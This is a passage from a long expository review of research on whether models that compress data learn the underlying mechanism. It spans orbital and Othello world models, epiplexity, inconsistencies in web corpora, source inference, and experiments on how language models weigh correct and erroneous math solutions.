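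Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. Symbolic regression returns a formula even for predictions that follow no law, so the five formulas may just be fits to the network's errors. In either case, the forces the network predicts do not follow Newton's law.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so its positions don't reveal the force on it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two labelled forces from every test orbit in the training data, which leaves only the distance to vary within the orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses. The formula it produced, *F* ∝ *m₁*/*eʳ*, correctly weakens with distance but is still wrong.

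In a smaller experiment, they gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five orbits and 2 percent of the forces, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law must appear many times in the models' training text. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, similarly found that gpt-4o often gave inconsistent answers to very different prompts that relied on the same information.

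### Enough of the board to move

Vafa and colleagues applied the same kind of test to Othello. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned networks to predict the label from the sequence of moves. A network that generalises by board should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board. Across many such data sets, it should give different answers for sequences that lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet the trained transformer's top prediction was a legal move more than 99 percent of the time.

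Different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and the trained transformer distinguished such boards less well (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some discs wrong but the set of legal moves right. If moves are random choices among the legal ones, a network needs only the set of legal moves to produce the shortest possible code for the next move.

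The networks had still learned other information about the board. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned them to predict which colour had more discs, and training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 percent. On whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, accuracy rose from 86 to 97 percent. These results fit the earlier findings from probes. A network can represent most of the board without using it by default when learning a new task.

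Probe results also depend on how the researcher describes the hidden variable. Vafa and colleagues note that in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probes for Othello-GPT's board gave different results when the researchers labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. These labels may suit the task better, because they make the rule for legal moves the same for both players. The inductive bias test avoids this problem because it depends only on whether two boards are the same, but it still requires the researcher to propose a mechanism to test for.

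### Ellipses or forces

The network's failure on orbits may have been due to its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) first examined how the network represented positions. Each of the 7,000 bins started with its own random vector, so the vectors of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones, and the network had to learn which bins were close together. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear readout of a bin's vector explained only 86 percent of the variance in its true coordinate. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly compute the distances that gravity depends on.

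Liu and colleagues found that, in small networks trained on sine waves, doubling the data cut the unexplained variance by a factor of about 2.2, while doubling the number of bins raised it by a factor of about 2.5.

They therefore gave the network continuous coordinates instead of tokens. With coordinates, however, each slightly wrong position became the input for the next prediction, so simulated planets soon fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network robust to such errors. On a simpler set of orbits around a single fixed sun, these networks predicted better than the best token-based ones at every amount of data tested.

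How well the improved networks represented forces depended on how many earlier positions they could use. When they could use 100, a linear probe recovered the parameters of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R²* of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the forces less well (about 0.9). When they could use only two, the probe recovered the forces with an *R²* of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the networks with the longer context Keplerian and those with the shorter context Newtonian.

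Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction because, over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

If a planet moves from 10.0 to 10.9 along one axis in one time step, it would reach 11.8 at the next without any force. If gravity slows it and it reaches only 11.7, the last term is −0.1. A network that receives only two positions has to get this term from the law of gravity, but one that receives 100 can instead fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

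The longer context also gave lower prediction errors. Liu and colleagues explain that noise affects a fitted ellipse less than a force computed from two nearby points. Choosing the context length by prediction error alone would therefore have led to the Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues instead chose the shorter context because they knew that in Newton's mechanics the next state depends only on the present position and velocity. They consider this a general assumption that nature follows local rules, and it is much weaker than supplying the law of gravity.

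They speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data. Their linear probes don't test this, and the sun's mass was the same in every orbit, so the networks never had to learn how force depends on mass. The results show that changing a network's design can make it compute forces, but they don't yet show that such a network would pass a test like that of Vafa and colleagues.

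Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a transformer to output a planet's next position and its angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Adding angular momentum improved the position forecasts, even though they didn't use that output. They also compared two networks that predicted a pendulum's motion from two images. The first repeatedly predicted visual features, while the second estimated the pendulum's angle and velocity and advanced them with a learned equation of motion. Over 400 steps, the typical error in the angle was about 51 degrees for the first network and 13 degrees for the second.

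In these experiments, knowledge of the mechanism improved prediction, but that knowledge came from equations built into the network and from training labels for quantities such as acceleration, not from compressing the observations. Christou and colleagues also warn that a network may estimate a physical quantity more accurately without making better long forecasts. For the forecasts to improve, the network has to use that quantity to generate the next state.

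### Molecules, materials and simulated worlds

Chemistry is a harder case, but there is still good reason to believe in a common mechanism, because the same physical laws govern molecules, materials and proteins. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models that take different descriptions of matter as input, including text strings, atomic coordinates and protein sequences. They gave the models the same structures and measured how much each structure's nearest neighbours overlapped across the models' representations.

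Edamadaka and colleagues found that models that read molecules as text had representations similar to those of models given three-dimensional coordinates. The two kinds of model aligned more closely than language and vision models have. They acknowledge that the comparison favoured alignment. The small molecules they used were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the text, which specifies how the atoms are connected, contained most of the relevant information. Among models of materials, those that predicted energy more accurately had representations more similar to the most accurate model's.

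Edamadaka and colleagues also tested the coordinate-based models on molecules very unlike the materials most of them had been trained on. The models' neighbourhoods matched less well on these molecules, but their representations as a whole became more alike. Nearly all the models had collapsed to similar representations that contained little information. So models can also have similar representations because they all leave out the same differences between structures.

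Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models are limited by their training data and don't yet encode truly universal structure. They also found that training data influenced the representations more than architecture did. Many of the models were trained on overlapping simulations, so their agreement on familiar materials could partly reflect the simulations rather than the physics behind them.

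*World models* are networks that predict how an environment will change, often in response to actions. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on simulated tasks like moving through a maze or handling a rope. Each used the same kind of predictor but received its images through a different pretrained vision network, which stayed fixed. During training, the predictors with transformer vision networks mostly became more similar to a reference model, but the one with ResNet, an older type of vision network, did not.

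The similarity of the vision networks doesn't fully explain the convergence. Early in training, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks that supplied their inputs, but they often became more alike later. Good performance doesn't guarantee convergence either. In one maze task, the ResNet-based model's representation was the least similar to the reference, even though the model succeeded in 76 percent of trials, compared with 72 to 74 percent for three models from the same family as the reference. In these tests, Li and colleagues compared the networks only with one another, not with the variables inside the simulators, so the results don't show whether world models converge on the mechanism.

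### A short program and a limited learner

Even a learner with an ideal design and unlimited data has limited computing time. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that because of this limit, a learner may extract more structure from data than there is in the program that generated it.

Their definition adds a time limit to the two-part code. Among all programs that can compute the probability of the data *X* (and generate samples) within a time *T*, let *P\** be the one that minimises

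length of *P* + expected value of log₂(1/*P(X)*).

The length of *P\** is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure available to a learner with that much time. The second term, evaluated for *P\**, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that learner.

An *elementary cellular automaton* is a simple mechanism to which this applies. It is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule, and the new state of a cell depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits specify the rule. Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise stays the same. A single 1 develops like this:

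- 0001000
- 0011100
- 0100010
- 1110111

Suppose a data set contains 10,000 starting rows of 64 cells, each paired with the row that follows 48 steps later, and the task is to predict the later row from the starting one. A program that runs the rule might be 200 bits long and leave nothing uncertain. A program that detects recurring patterns and approximates their movement might be 5,000 bits long and leave 20 bits uncertain per row, for a total of 205,000. A program that treats every cell as a coin toss might be 100 bits long and leave all 64 bits of each row uncertain, for a total of 640,100. With enough time, the program that runs the rule has the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 200 bits. If the time limit rules out 48 successive updates but allows the pattern program, the epiplexity rises to 5,000 bits, although the mechanism hasn't changed.

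Finzi and colleagues trained language models on this task with three rules. They estimated epiplexity from neural network training because nobody can search through all programs. Their simplest estimate, which uses the same idea as prequential coding, is the area between the loss curve and the final loss.

Rules 15, 30 and 54 each take only eight bits to specify. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so after 48 steps the pattern has only moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly, and the estimated epiplexity was low. Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour, but reverses the value if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. The networks made no progress on this rule, and the later rows remained as unpredictable to them as coin tosses. The rule can be learned in some settings, since networks did learn to predict its output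 after 4 steps on rows of 32 cells. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training and the epiplexity was high.

In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a network that predicts the final row directly with one that works through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as its budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step network had probably found the rule and was applying it repeatedly, while the direct network had learned about patterns that travel along the row and collide. The estimates measure how much the networks learned but not what they learned, so confirming this interpretation would require examining the networks'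 internals. They expect such a sudden simplification to be rare with natural data.

Predicting data can require a method that the program generating the data never uses. In another of their experiments, a table gives the probability of each of eight symbols after each of the others, and a program draws a sequence from it. The network is given the sequence and only part of the table. To predict well, it must use that part and estimate the rest from the symbols so far. The trained networks reached a loss that requires doing both, so they had learned to estimate probabilities, which the generating program never does.

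What a network learns can also depend on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. Both orders contain the same total information, but the second was harder to predict, which gave a higher loss, and had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, networks trained on the second order were as good at chess puzzles as those trained on the first, and better at judging which side was ahead.

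Whether the best compressor contains the generator therefore depends on whether computing time is limited. Without a time limit, the best two-part code for enough of rule 54's output would contain the rule or something equivalent. With a limit, the best available compressor may contain the rule, almost nothing (as with rule 30), or a longer description of the rule's consequences. Such a description can be accurate, as Kepler's ellipses are for orbits that Newton's law produces. But if the mechanism changes by one of rule 54's eight bits, a learner that has the rule only needs to correct that bit, while a learner that has a catalogue of moving patterns may have to start again.

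## Is a text corpus the product of one mechanism?

Many processes produce the text that language models learn from, whereas a cellular automaton produces every row with one rule. People with different beliefs and purposes wrote most of the text, other language models wrote a growing share, and developers chose what to keep. These departures from a single mechanism affect different forms of the assumption, and researchers have measured only some of them.

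### Contradictions in an encyclopedia

English Wikipedia should be a favourable case for the strong form, because its editors try to keep it accurate. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimated what share of its facts contradict something else in it. They built CLAIRE, a system in which a language model searches Wikipedia for passages that conflict with a given fact, and ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3 percent of the sample (99 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 5.0 percent).

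The overall rate of 3.3 percent is a lower bound because the search can miss contradictions. It also excludes errors that no other passage contradicts. Semnani and colleagues also give rates by subject, from 5.6 percent for mathematics to 17.7 percent for history. These are hard to reconcile with the overall rate, which is lower than all of them, so the ranking of subjects is probably more reliable than the values.

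They also collected 331 contradictions from Wikipedia's most important articles. About 55 percent were numerical, and in roughly two-fifths of those the two numbers, often years, differed by one. In a case with a larger gap, one passage dates a French ducal title to 1515, while a table elsewhere dates it to 1492. A model can treat small errors like these as noise, like the disagreement between two thermometers. Disputes between groups of authors with opposing beliefs are not this kind of error, and the Wikipedia figure gives little idea of how common they are on the open web.

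### Text that isn't a report

Much writing doesn't report observations. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "unicorn" and "Sherlock Holmes" refer to nothing, that words such as "if" don't seem to be about the world, and that many philosophers think the same of "good" and "ought". Such words still have a stable place in a model's representations. Dragons don't exist, but the English vector for "dragon" is close to those for "serpent" and "monster", and the vectors for the corresponding Portuguese words are also close together.

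Fiction, like the collection of ghost stories, is compatible with the weak and middle forms of the assumption, but it is a problem for the strong form and for any argument that treats agreement as a sign of truth. Thousands of authors agree that Holmes lived in Baker Street because they have read the same stories or heard about them from someone who has.

Advertising, propaganda and lies describe the real world, but their writers want something from the reader. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes an author as someone who has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate based on both, and then writes a text to carry out that intention. If two sellers know that a boat leaks and only the honest one mentions it, their texts differ even though the world and their beliefs about it are the same.

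### Change, copying and omission

Some statements in a corpus seem to contradict each other only because they were written at different times. "The mayor is Smith" and "the mayor is Jones" may each have been true when written, and CLAIRE sometimes flagged such pairs by mistake. If a developer pools ten years of text and shuffles it, every document drawn from the pool comes from the same distribution. But next year's text comes from a different distribution, so a model that matches the pool perfectly may predict the new text badly.

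Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, think it plausible that Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, states the capital of the United States a million times. Very few of those mentions are independent observations. The repetition does no harm when the claim is true. But suppose 60 of 100 documents give answer A because they copy one page, while the other 40 give answer B because their authors each checked for themselves. Most documents then support A, even though it has only one independent source and B has 40.

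Selective reporting can mislead even if every report is true and no two conflict. Suppose a town has a fire on 2 percent of nights, and its newspaper reports every fire but only one quiet night in twenty. Over 1,000 nights, it prints 20 reports of fires and 49 of quiet nights. The shortest code for these reports gives fires a probability of 29 percent. The strong form holds here without exception, yet the model would overestimate how often fires occur unless it also learned how the newspaper chooses its stories.

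### Text written by machines

Language models became a major source of web text only after 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 percent of pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had generated or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots going back to 2019 and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

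To get these figures, Visokay and colleagues corrected for errors in the software that detects machine-written text. Suppose a detector flags 60 percent of machine-written pages and 2 percent of human-written ones. If it flags 16 percent of a sample, the true share of machine-written pages is (0.16 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or about 24 percent. They estimated the detector's error rates from texts of known origin and from early snapshots, in which nearly every flag must have been a false alarm. Their correction therefore depends on how closely those texts resemble the machine-written text now on the web.

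It is hard to tell how much difference the correction makes. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran one of the same detectors on English pages from the same archive and reported an uncorrected share of 10 percent for July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimate for English pages is 32.8 percent. If missed pages explained the whole gap, the detector would have to miss about 70 percent of machine-written pages. But the two teams also sampled pages differently, so the correction may not be the only cause. For now, the share of English pages with machine-written text could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

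The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Pew Research Center, which published their study, notes that Dolezal and colleagues found a similar share, 35 percent, for new websites in the Internet Archive. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* averages the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles and estimates that about half of new articles are mainly AI-generated, with little change since early 2025. Graphite, a marketing agency, counted only articles and lists. A steady share of new articles can keep raising the share of all pages, but wouldn't by itself make that share rise faster. If both measurements are right, other kinds of pages or other languages must account for the acceleration.

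Web snapshots from 2019 and 2026 don't share a distribution, so the weak form fails for web text over this period. Machine-written text also makes documents less independent. A language model's answer derives from earlier documents, so a page that repeats the answer is closer to a copy of them than to a new observation. This doesn't apply to every page in the estimate, since some contain a person's own observations that a model has only reworded.

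### The developer's choices

The share of machine-written text in a training corpus can differ from its share of the web, because developers filter pages and decide how much to take from each source. According to Visokay and colleagues, 29.5 percent of pages on .com sites contain machine-written text, compared with 5.8 percent on .gov sites, so a developer who favours .gov sites will get less machine-written text.

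The same choices affect how often each answer appears. Suppose answer A appears in 90 percent of encyclopedia documents and 40 percent of forum documents. If 40 percent of the corpus comes from encyclopedias and 60 percent from forums, A appears in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60 percent of all documents. If the encyclopedias' share is raised to 80 percent, A appears in 80 percent of all documents, although neither the world nor any author's opinion has changed. Because the data-generating process includes the selection of records, the developer is part of the mechanism. It is a separate dispute whether a distribution that depends on such choices counts as the true one.

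### A mixture is still one process

Text this varied can still come from a single process, because a mixture of sources is itself a single process, as with the shepherd and the postmistress. A defender of the argument from compression to truth can add that when many independent authors agree, the shortest explanation is usually that they describe the same world.

Suppose ten authors answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. If yes and no are equally likely to be correct, coding the ten answers separately takes 10 bits. A code can instead record the correct answer, which takes 1 bit, and then whether each author got it right, which takes 0.469 bits per author, for a total of 5.7 bits. This code is shorter because it includes a hidden variable that all the answers depend on, in this case the correct answer.

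But the code would be just as short if all ten had copied the same mistaken almanac, each with a 10 percent chance of a copying error. The hidden variable would then be the almanac's answer, and text often doesn't show who copied whom.

Disagreement is a harder test. If 60 percent of documents answer A and 40 percent answer B, a model that knows only these frequencies needs

0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.971 bits

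for each answer. If the surrounding text reveals the source, and the source fixes the answer, the answer costs nothing. Weaker clues help too. If the surrounding text points to the right source 90 percent of the time, whichever source it is, the cost falls to 0.46 bits.

Identifying the source also takes bits. If the source affected only this one answer, identifying it would take the same 0.971 bits and save nothing. But sources also differ in vocabulary, tone and their answers to other questions. Suppose a document answers ten questions, and its source determines all ten answers. A model that treats the questions as unrelated needs 9.71 bits to encode the answers, while a model that infers the source from the first answer needs 0.971 bits for all ten.

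None of these numbers would change if A and B were swapped throughout the corpus. A model can compress the corpus better by learning who gives which answer, but this doesn't show which answer is right. Something else could still lead the model to favor one answer, such as a difference in how compressible the true and false answers are. Researchers test this by training models on competing true and false rules.

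### Inferring the source

Some theories of language models give them exactly this task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use it to explain *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They assume that each document begins with the choice of a hidden concept, such as the typical form of a short biography. A machine with hidden states then emits the tokens, with transition probabilities set by the concept. An ideal predictor averages over the possible concepts:

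*p(next | text)* = Σ *p(next | concept, text)* × *p(concept | text)*.

The second factor changes as the text goes on. Suppose the concept is the source of a document, with a 60 percent chance of source A and a 40 percent chance of source B. If three sentences in a row are each three times as likely under B as under A, the odds of B become 0.4 × 27 to 0.6, or 18 to 1. B then has a probability of about 95 percent, and the answer B takes only 0.08 bits to encode.

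A prompt made of examples is unnatural text. "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" might follow one another in a prompt, whereas a real biography would go on from Einstein's nationality to his profession. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, if each example adds more evidence about the concept they share than the unnatural transitions between examples remove. The proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of those that generated the training data.

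They also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on artificial documents of this kind. Both showed in-context learning, which depended crucially on the hidden concepts in the training data. Larger networks learned better from examples even when their training loss matched that of smaller ones. The theory doesn't explain this, because its predictions depend only on the training distribution. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) calls the general approach a prominent theory of in-context learning and notes that the hidden variable can be anything from a writing style to the parameters of a mathematical task.

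Andreas applied the same reasoning to authors who contradict one another. He imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten propositions by a single author, and trained an LSTM on them without identifying the authors.

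Of the articles the network then produced, 31 percent were consistent with a type A author and 33 percent with a type B author, while the other 36 percent fitted only type O. A linear probe on the network's representation of the fifth token identified the author's type with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for type A articles, it produced type A propositions 89 percent of the time. The encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, but its individual articles were consistent enough for the network to learn what each type of author believed.

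Andreas therefore argues that we shouldn't expect a model trained on such a corpus to hold beliefs of its own, because the beliefs exist only for the authors it imitates. He cites an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing its value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. But real authors don't just list their beliefs, and Andreas notes that language models sometimes contradict themselves within a single passage, which suggests that they model authors imperfectly.

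### From authors to truthful authors

A model might also learn that some kinds of author are usually right. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful authors share features such as a formal style, and so form a group with a common *persona*. A model that recognises this group could use signs of the persona on one subject to give truthful answers on another.

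They tested this with Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular false answers. A probe given only Alpaca's representation of a question could predict better than chance whether the model would answer truthfully. They then fine-tuned the model on true answers to some of the questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of answers that human judges rated truthful rose from 32 to 58 percent. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 7 percent, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not improve it.

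The model may have learned something simpler than truthfulness, such as answering "no", which Joshi and colleagues note is often correct because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On a separate collection of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the share of truthful responses only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31 percent. So the evidence that the effect of fine-tuning carries over to another test is stronger for false answers than for true ones.

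They also trained small networks on equations written by artificial agents. Each operation had two interpretations, and the researchers picked one at random to call true. When the same agents used the true interpretation for nearly every operation, a probe could predict whether the network's answer would be true. Prediction was harder when each agent was truthful about a different set of operations. Because the choice was random, nothing in the equations marked either interpretation as true. The networks could learn only which agents tended to agree with one another, and the other group's interpretations could equally well have been called true.

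### A text that never contradicts itself

Łukasz Dębowski's *Santa Fe process* models text with facts instead of authors as the hidden variables. *There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (2022) describes it as an infinite text of statements of the form "the *k*-th fact equals *z*ₖ", where each *z*ₖ is a random bit that stays the same throughout. The fact number *k* in each statement is chosen at random with probability proportional to *k*^(−α), where α is greater than 1, so a few facts appear often and most appear very rarely. With α = 2, 61 percent of statements are about the first fact, 15 percent about the second and 0.006 percent about the hundredth. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) calls the sequence of bits "knowledge" and the sequence of choices "narration".

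The value of a fact takes 1 bit to encode at its first mention and none afterwards, because the text never contradicts itself. A text of *n* statements covers a number of facts roughly proportional to *n*^(1/α). With α = 2, a text 100 times as long covers about 10 times as many facts. A learner that keeps shortening its code for such a text therefore has to learn more and more of the facts.

That conclusion depends on the strong form, which is part of the model's definition. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) defends the strong form as an idealisation, arguing that human texts describe facts repetitively and mostly consistently. It says these facts may concern an unchanging reality or an evolving historical heritage. A fact here can be anything that texts repeat consistently, including Sherlock Holmes's address.

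The model can accommodate some change in the facts. *Multiperiodic Processes* describes a variant in which each fact occasionally flips, and the power law still holds if the flips are rare enough. If a fact has a 1 percent chance of having changed since its last mention, encoding the next mention takes an average of 0.08 bits instead of none. Lasting disagreement between authors is harder to accommodate. If some authors always gave one value for a fact and others always gave the opposite, the shortest code would have to keep track of the authors as well.

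### Telling the model the source

If models benefit from working out a document's source, labeling the source should help them learn. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on artificial biographies with randomly chosen details such as birthplaces and employers. One-eighth of the training text described people whose details the models saw 100 times each. The rest was "junk" drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. The junk cut the models' capacity for the useful facts by a factor of up to 20. With a special token at the start of every useful biography, capacity fell only by a factor of 2, and it didn't fall at all when the models saw the useful facts 300 times.

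Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org and conclude that models can detect for themselves which domains are rich in knowledge. In their experiment, however, the same procedure generated the junk and the useful biographies, so neither was more accurate. The junk was repeated too rarely to learn. When it described the same 1,000 people again and again, it did no harm even without the token. The token therefore marked text with learnable facts, and a domain label could also help a model learn falsehoods that a site kept repeating.

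Source labels also help with real web text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the web address at the start of each document and removed the addresses near the end of training so the models could work without them. This sped up training by as much as 33 percent, though the paper does not explain how the addresses help.

Later experiments found limits to the method. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text generated from known grammars and found that labels made models worse at inferring the hidden source of a text from a short passage. Under Xie and colleagues' theory, a possible reason is that when a label already identifies the source, a model can predict the text well without learning to infer it. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels sped up training, and that combining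 web addresses with quality scores did not help further. But even coarse labels made a document's topic easier to read from the model's representations, so a label can change what a model represents without making it learn faster.

Labels can also steer a trained model. In the experiments with web addresses, adding a suitable address to the prompt improved the models' performance on some tasks and reduced harmful output. The models had learned how text differs from site to site, and the person writing the prompt chose which site to imitate.

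## What does a model learn from a corpus that contradicts itself?

Suppose half the documents in a corpus answer a question correctly and half answer it wrongly. Frequency alone wouldn't lead a model to prefer either answer, but the correct answers might be easier to compress. For example, correct solutions to arithmetic problems all follow from a few rules, whereas careless mistakes have no such pattern. Krestnikov tested whether this difference makes language models favor correct answers by training them on math problems with contradictory solutions.

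The idea comes from the two-part code of MDL. To describe such a corpus, a learner needs

*L(T₁)* + *L(T₂)* + *L(z)* + *L(answers | T₁, T₂, z)*

bits, where *T₁* is the correct system of rules, *T₂* is whatever produces the wrong answers, and *z* records which of the two produced each answer. Suppose there are 5,000 problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly, and the correct rules take 200 bits. If the wrong answers follow equally simple false rules, those rules also take 200 bits and determine every wrong answer. If each wrong answer is instead a random choice among 16 possible mistakes, it takes 4 bits of its own, or 20,000 bits for the whole corpus. Krestnikov expected models to favour the correct answers in the second case, where the mistakes are so much more expensive, but not in the first.

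This expectation doesn't follow from the code-length identity. In both cases half the solutions to each problem are correct, so a perfect compressor would give the correct answer a probability of 50 percent, however many bits the mistakes take to encode. If a trained network prefers the truth, that preference must come from the way the network falls short of the best code. Krestnikov presents the MDL reasoning as motivation for the experiments, not as a theorem about trained networks.

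### Random and coherent errors

A program generated the problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives, and wrote out each solution step by step. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* correctly expands to 6*x* + 15 − 4*x*, which simplifies to 2*x* + 15. A *random error* is a plausible slip at some step, such as writing 2*x* + 11 at the end. A *coherent error* comes from one false rule applied to every problem of the same type. Under the rule *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, the answer here is 2*x* + 5.

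The first version of the preprint *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (March 2026) measured the models' preferences by *pair accuracy*, the share of problems for which a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. With equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, pair accuracy was 83.1 percent for random errors. For coherent errors it stayed between 47.2 and 52.6 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. It seemed that models could filter out random errors but not coherent ones.

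Pair accuracy exaggerates the difference, though. A model that only copies frequencies from a corpus where half the answers are correct gives the correct answer a probability of 50 percent. If there is one wrong answer, it also gets 50 percent, and the two tie. If the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets 5 percent, so the correct answer is more probable than whichever one the test compares it with. The model then has a pair accuracy of 100 percent, even though the wrong answers together still have a probability of 50 percent.

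In the current version, Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced. The correct answer's share of the total is

*P*(correct) / ( *P*(correct) + Σ *P*(wrong) ).

A model that copies frequencies scores 50 percent on this measure, whether there is one possible wrong answer or twenty.

At 86 million parameters, the largest size in the main experiment, the correct answer's share against random errors was 59.0 percent, while pair accuracy on the same problems was 87.4 percent. Against errors that followed a coherent rule, the share ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 percent across the four sizes tested. These wrong solutions were slightly shorter than the correct ones, which made them a little more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the share ranged from 46.7 to 49.3 percent.

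For random errors, the smaller models had shares of 18.6, 31.6 and 44.1 percent, at 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters. These low shares are weak evidence of whether small networks favor true or false answers, because a network that is bad at arithmetic spreads its probability over many wrong answers, and this measure counts all of them. Krestnikov checked the size of this effect with networks trained only on correct solutions, which should score close to 100 percent. Those with 86 million parameters scored 99.7 percent, but those with 3.5 million scored only 64.1.

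At 86 million parameters, the result was almost the same for a second corpus, in which each problem appears once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The correct answer's share was 59.4 percent for random errors and 50.1 percent for coherent ones. Here the preference against random errors already appeared at 12 million parameters.

These networks have a modest preference for truth, which slightly lengthens the code. Recording whether a solution is correct or wrong takes 1 bit if the network assigns each a probability of 50 percent, and about 1.02 bits if it assigns 59 percent to correct and 41 percent to wrong. A network that compressed this corpus better would have a weaker preference for truth.

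The preference for correct answers also persisted when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones. With two random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer's share of the probability was 44.9 percent, compared with the 33.3 percent that copying frequencies would give. With four errors, its share was 36.1 percent, compared with 20 percent, but nearly two-thirds of the probability still went to wrong answers.

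Krestnikov also let the models write their own solutions, always choosing the most probable next character. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of problems correctly, compared with 35.5 percent for models trained with coherent errors. Some of this gap could arise because random errors are spread over many answers, so the correct answer can rank first without holding most of the probability. That is still useful to someone who sees only the top answer. Similarly, the majority of the 21 villagers with independent diaries was right because their mistakes didn't match.

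### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version claimed that a model prefers the truth more strongly when the description of a false system is longer. Its evidence was an experiment that replaced the single false rule with several and picked one at random for each problem. Pair accuracy rose steadily, from 46.6 percent with one false rule to 88.3 percent with ten. But on the new measure, the correct answer's share fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent.

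Another experiment used a false rule that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent as the number of constants increased. Its share against all possible wrong answers was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent, respectively. The apparent trend in both experiments arose because the models couldn't predict which wrong answer would appear. Comparing the correct answer with only one wrong answer made this uncertainty look like a preference for truth.

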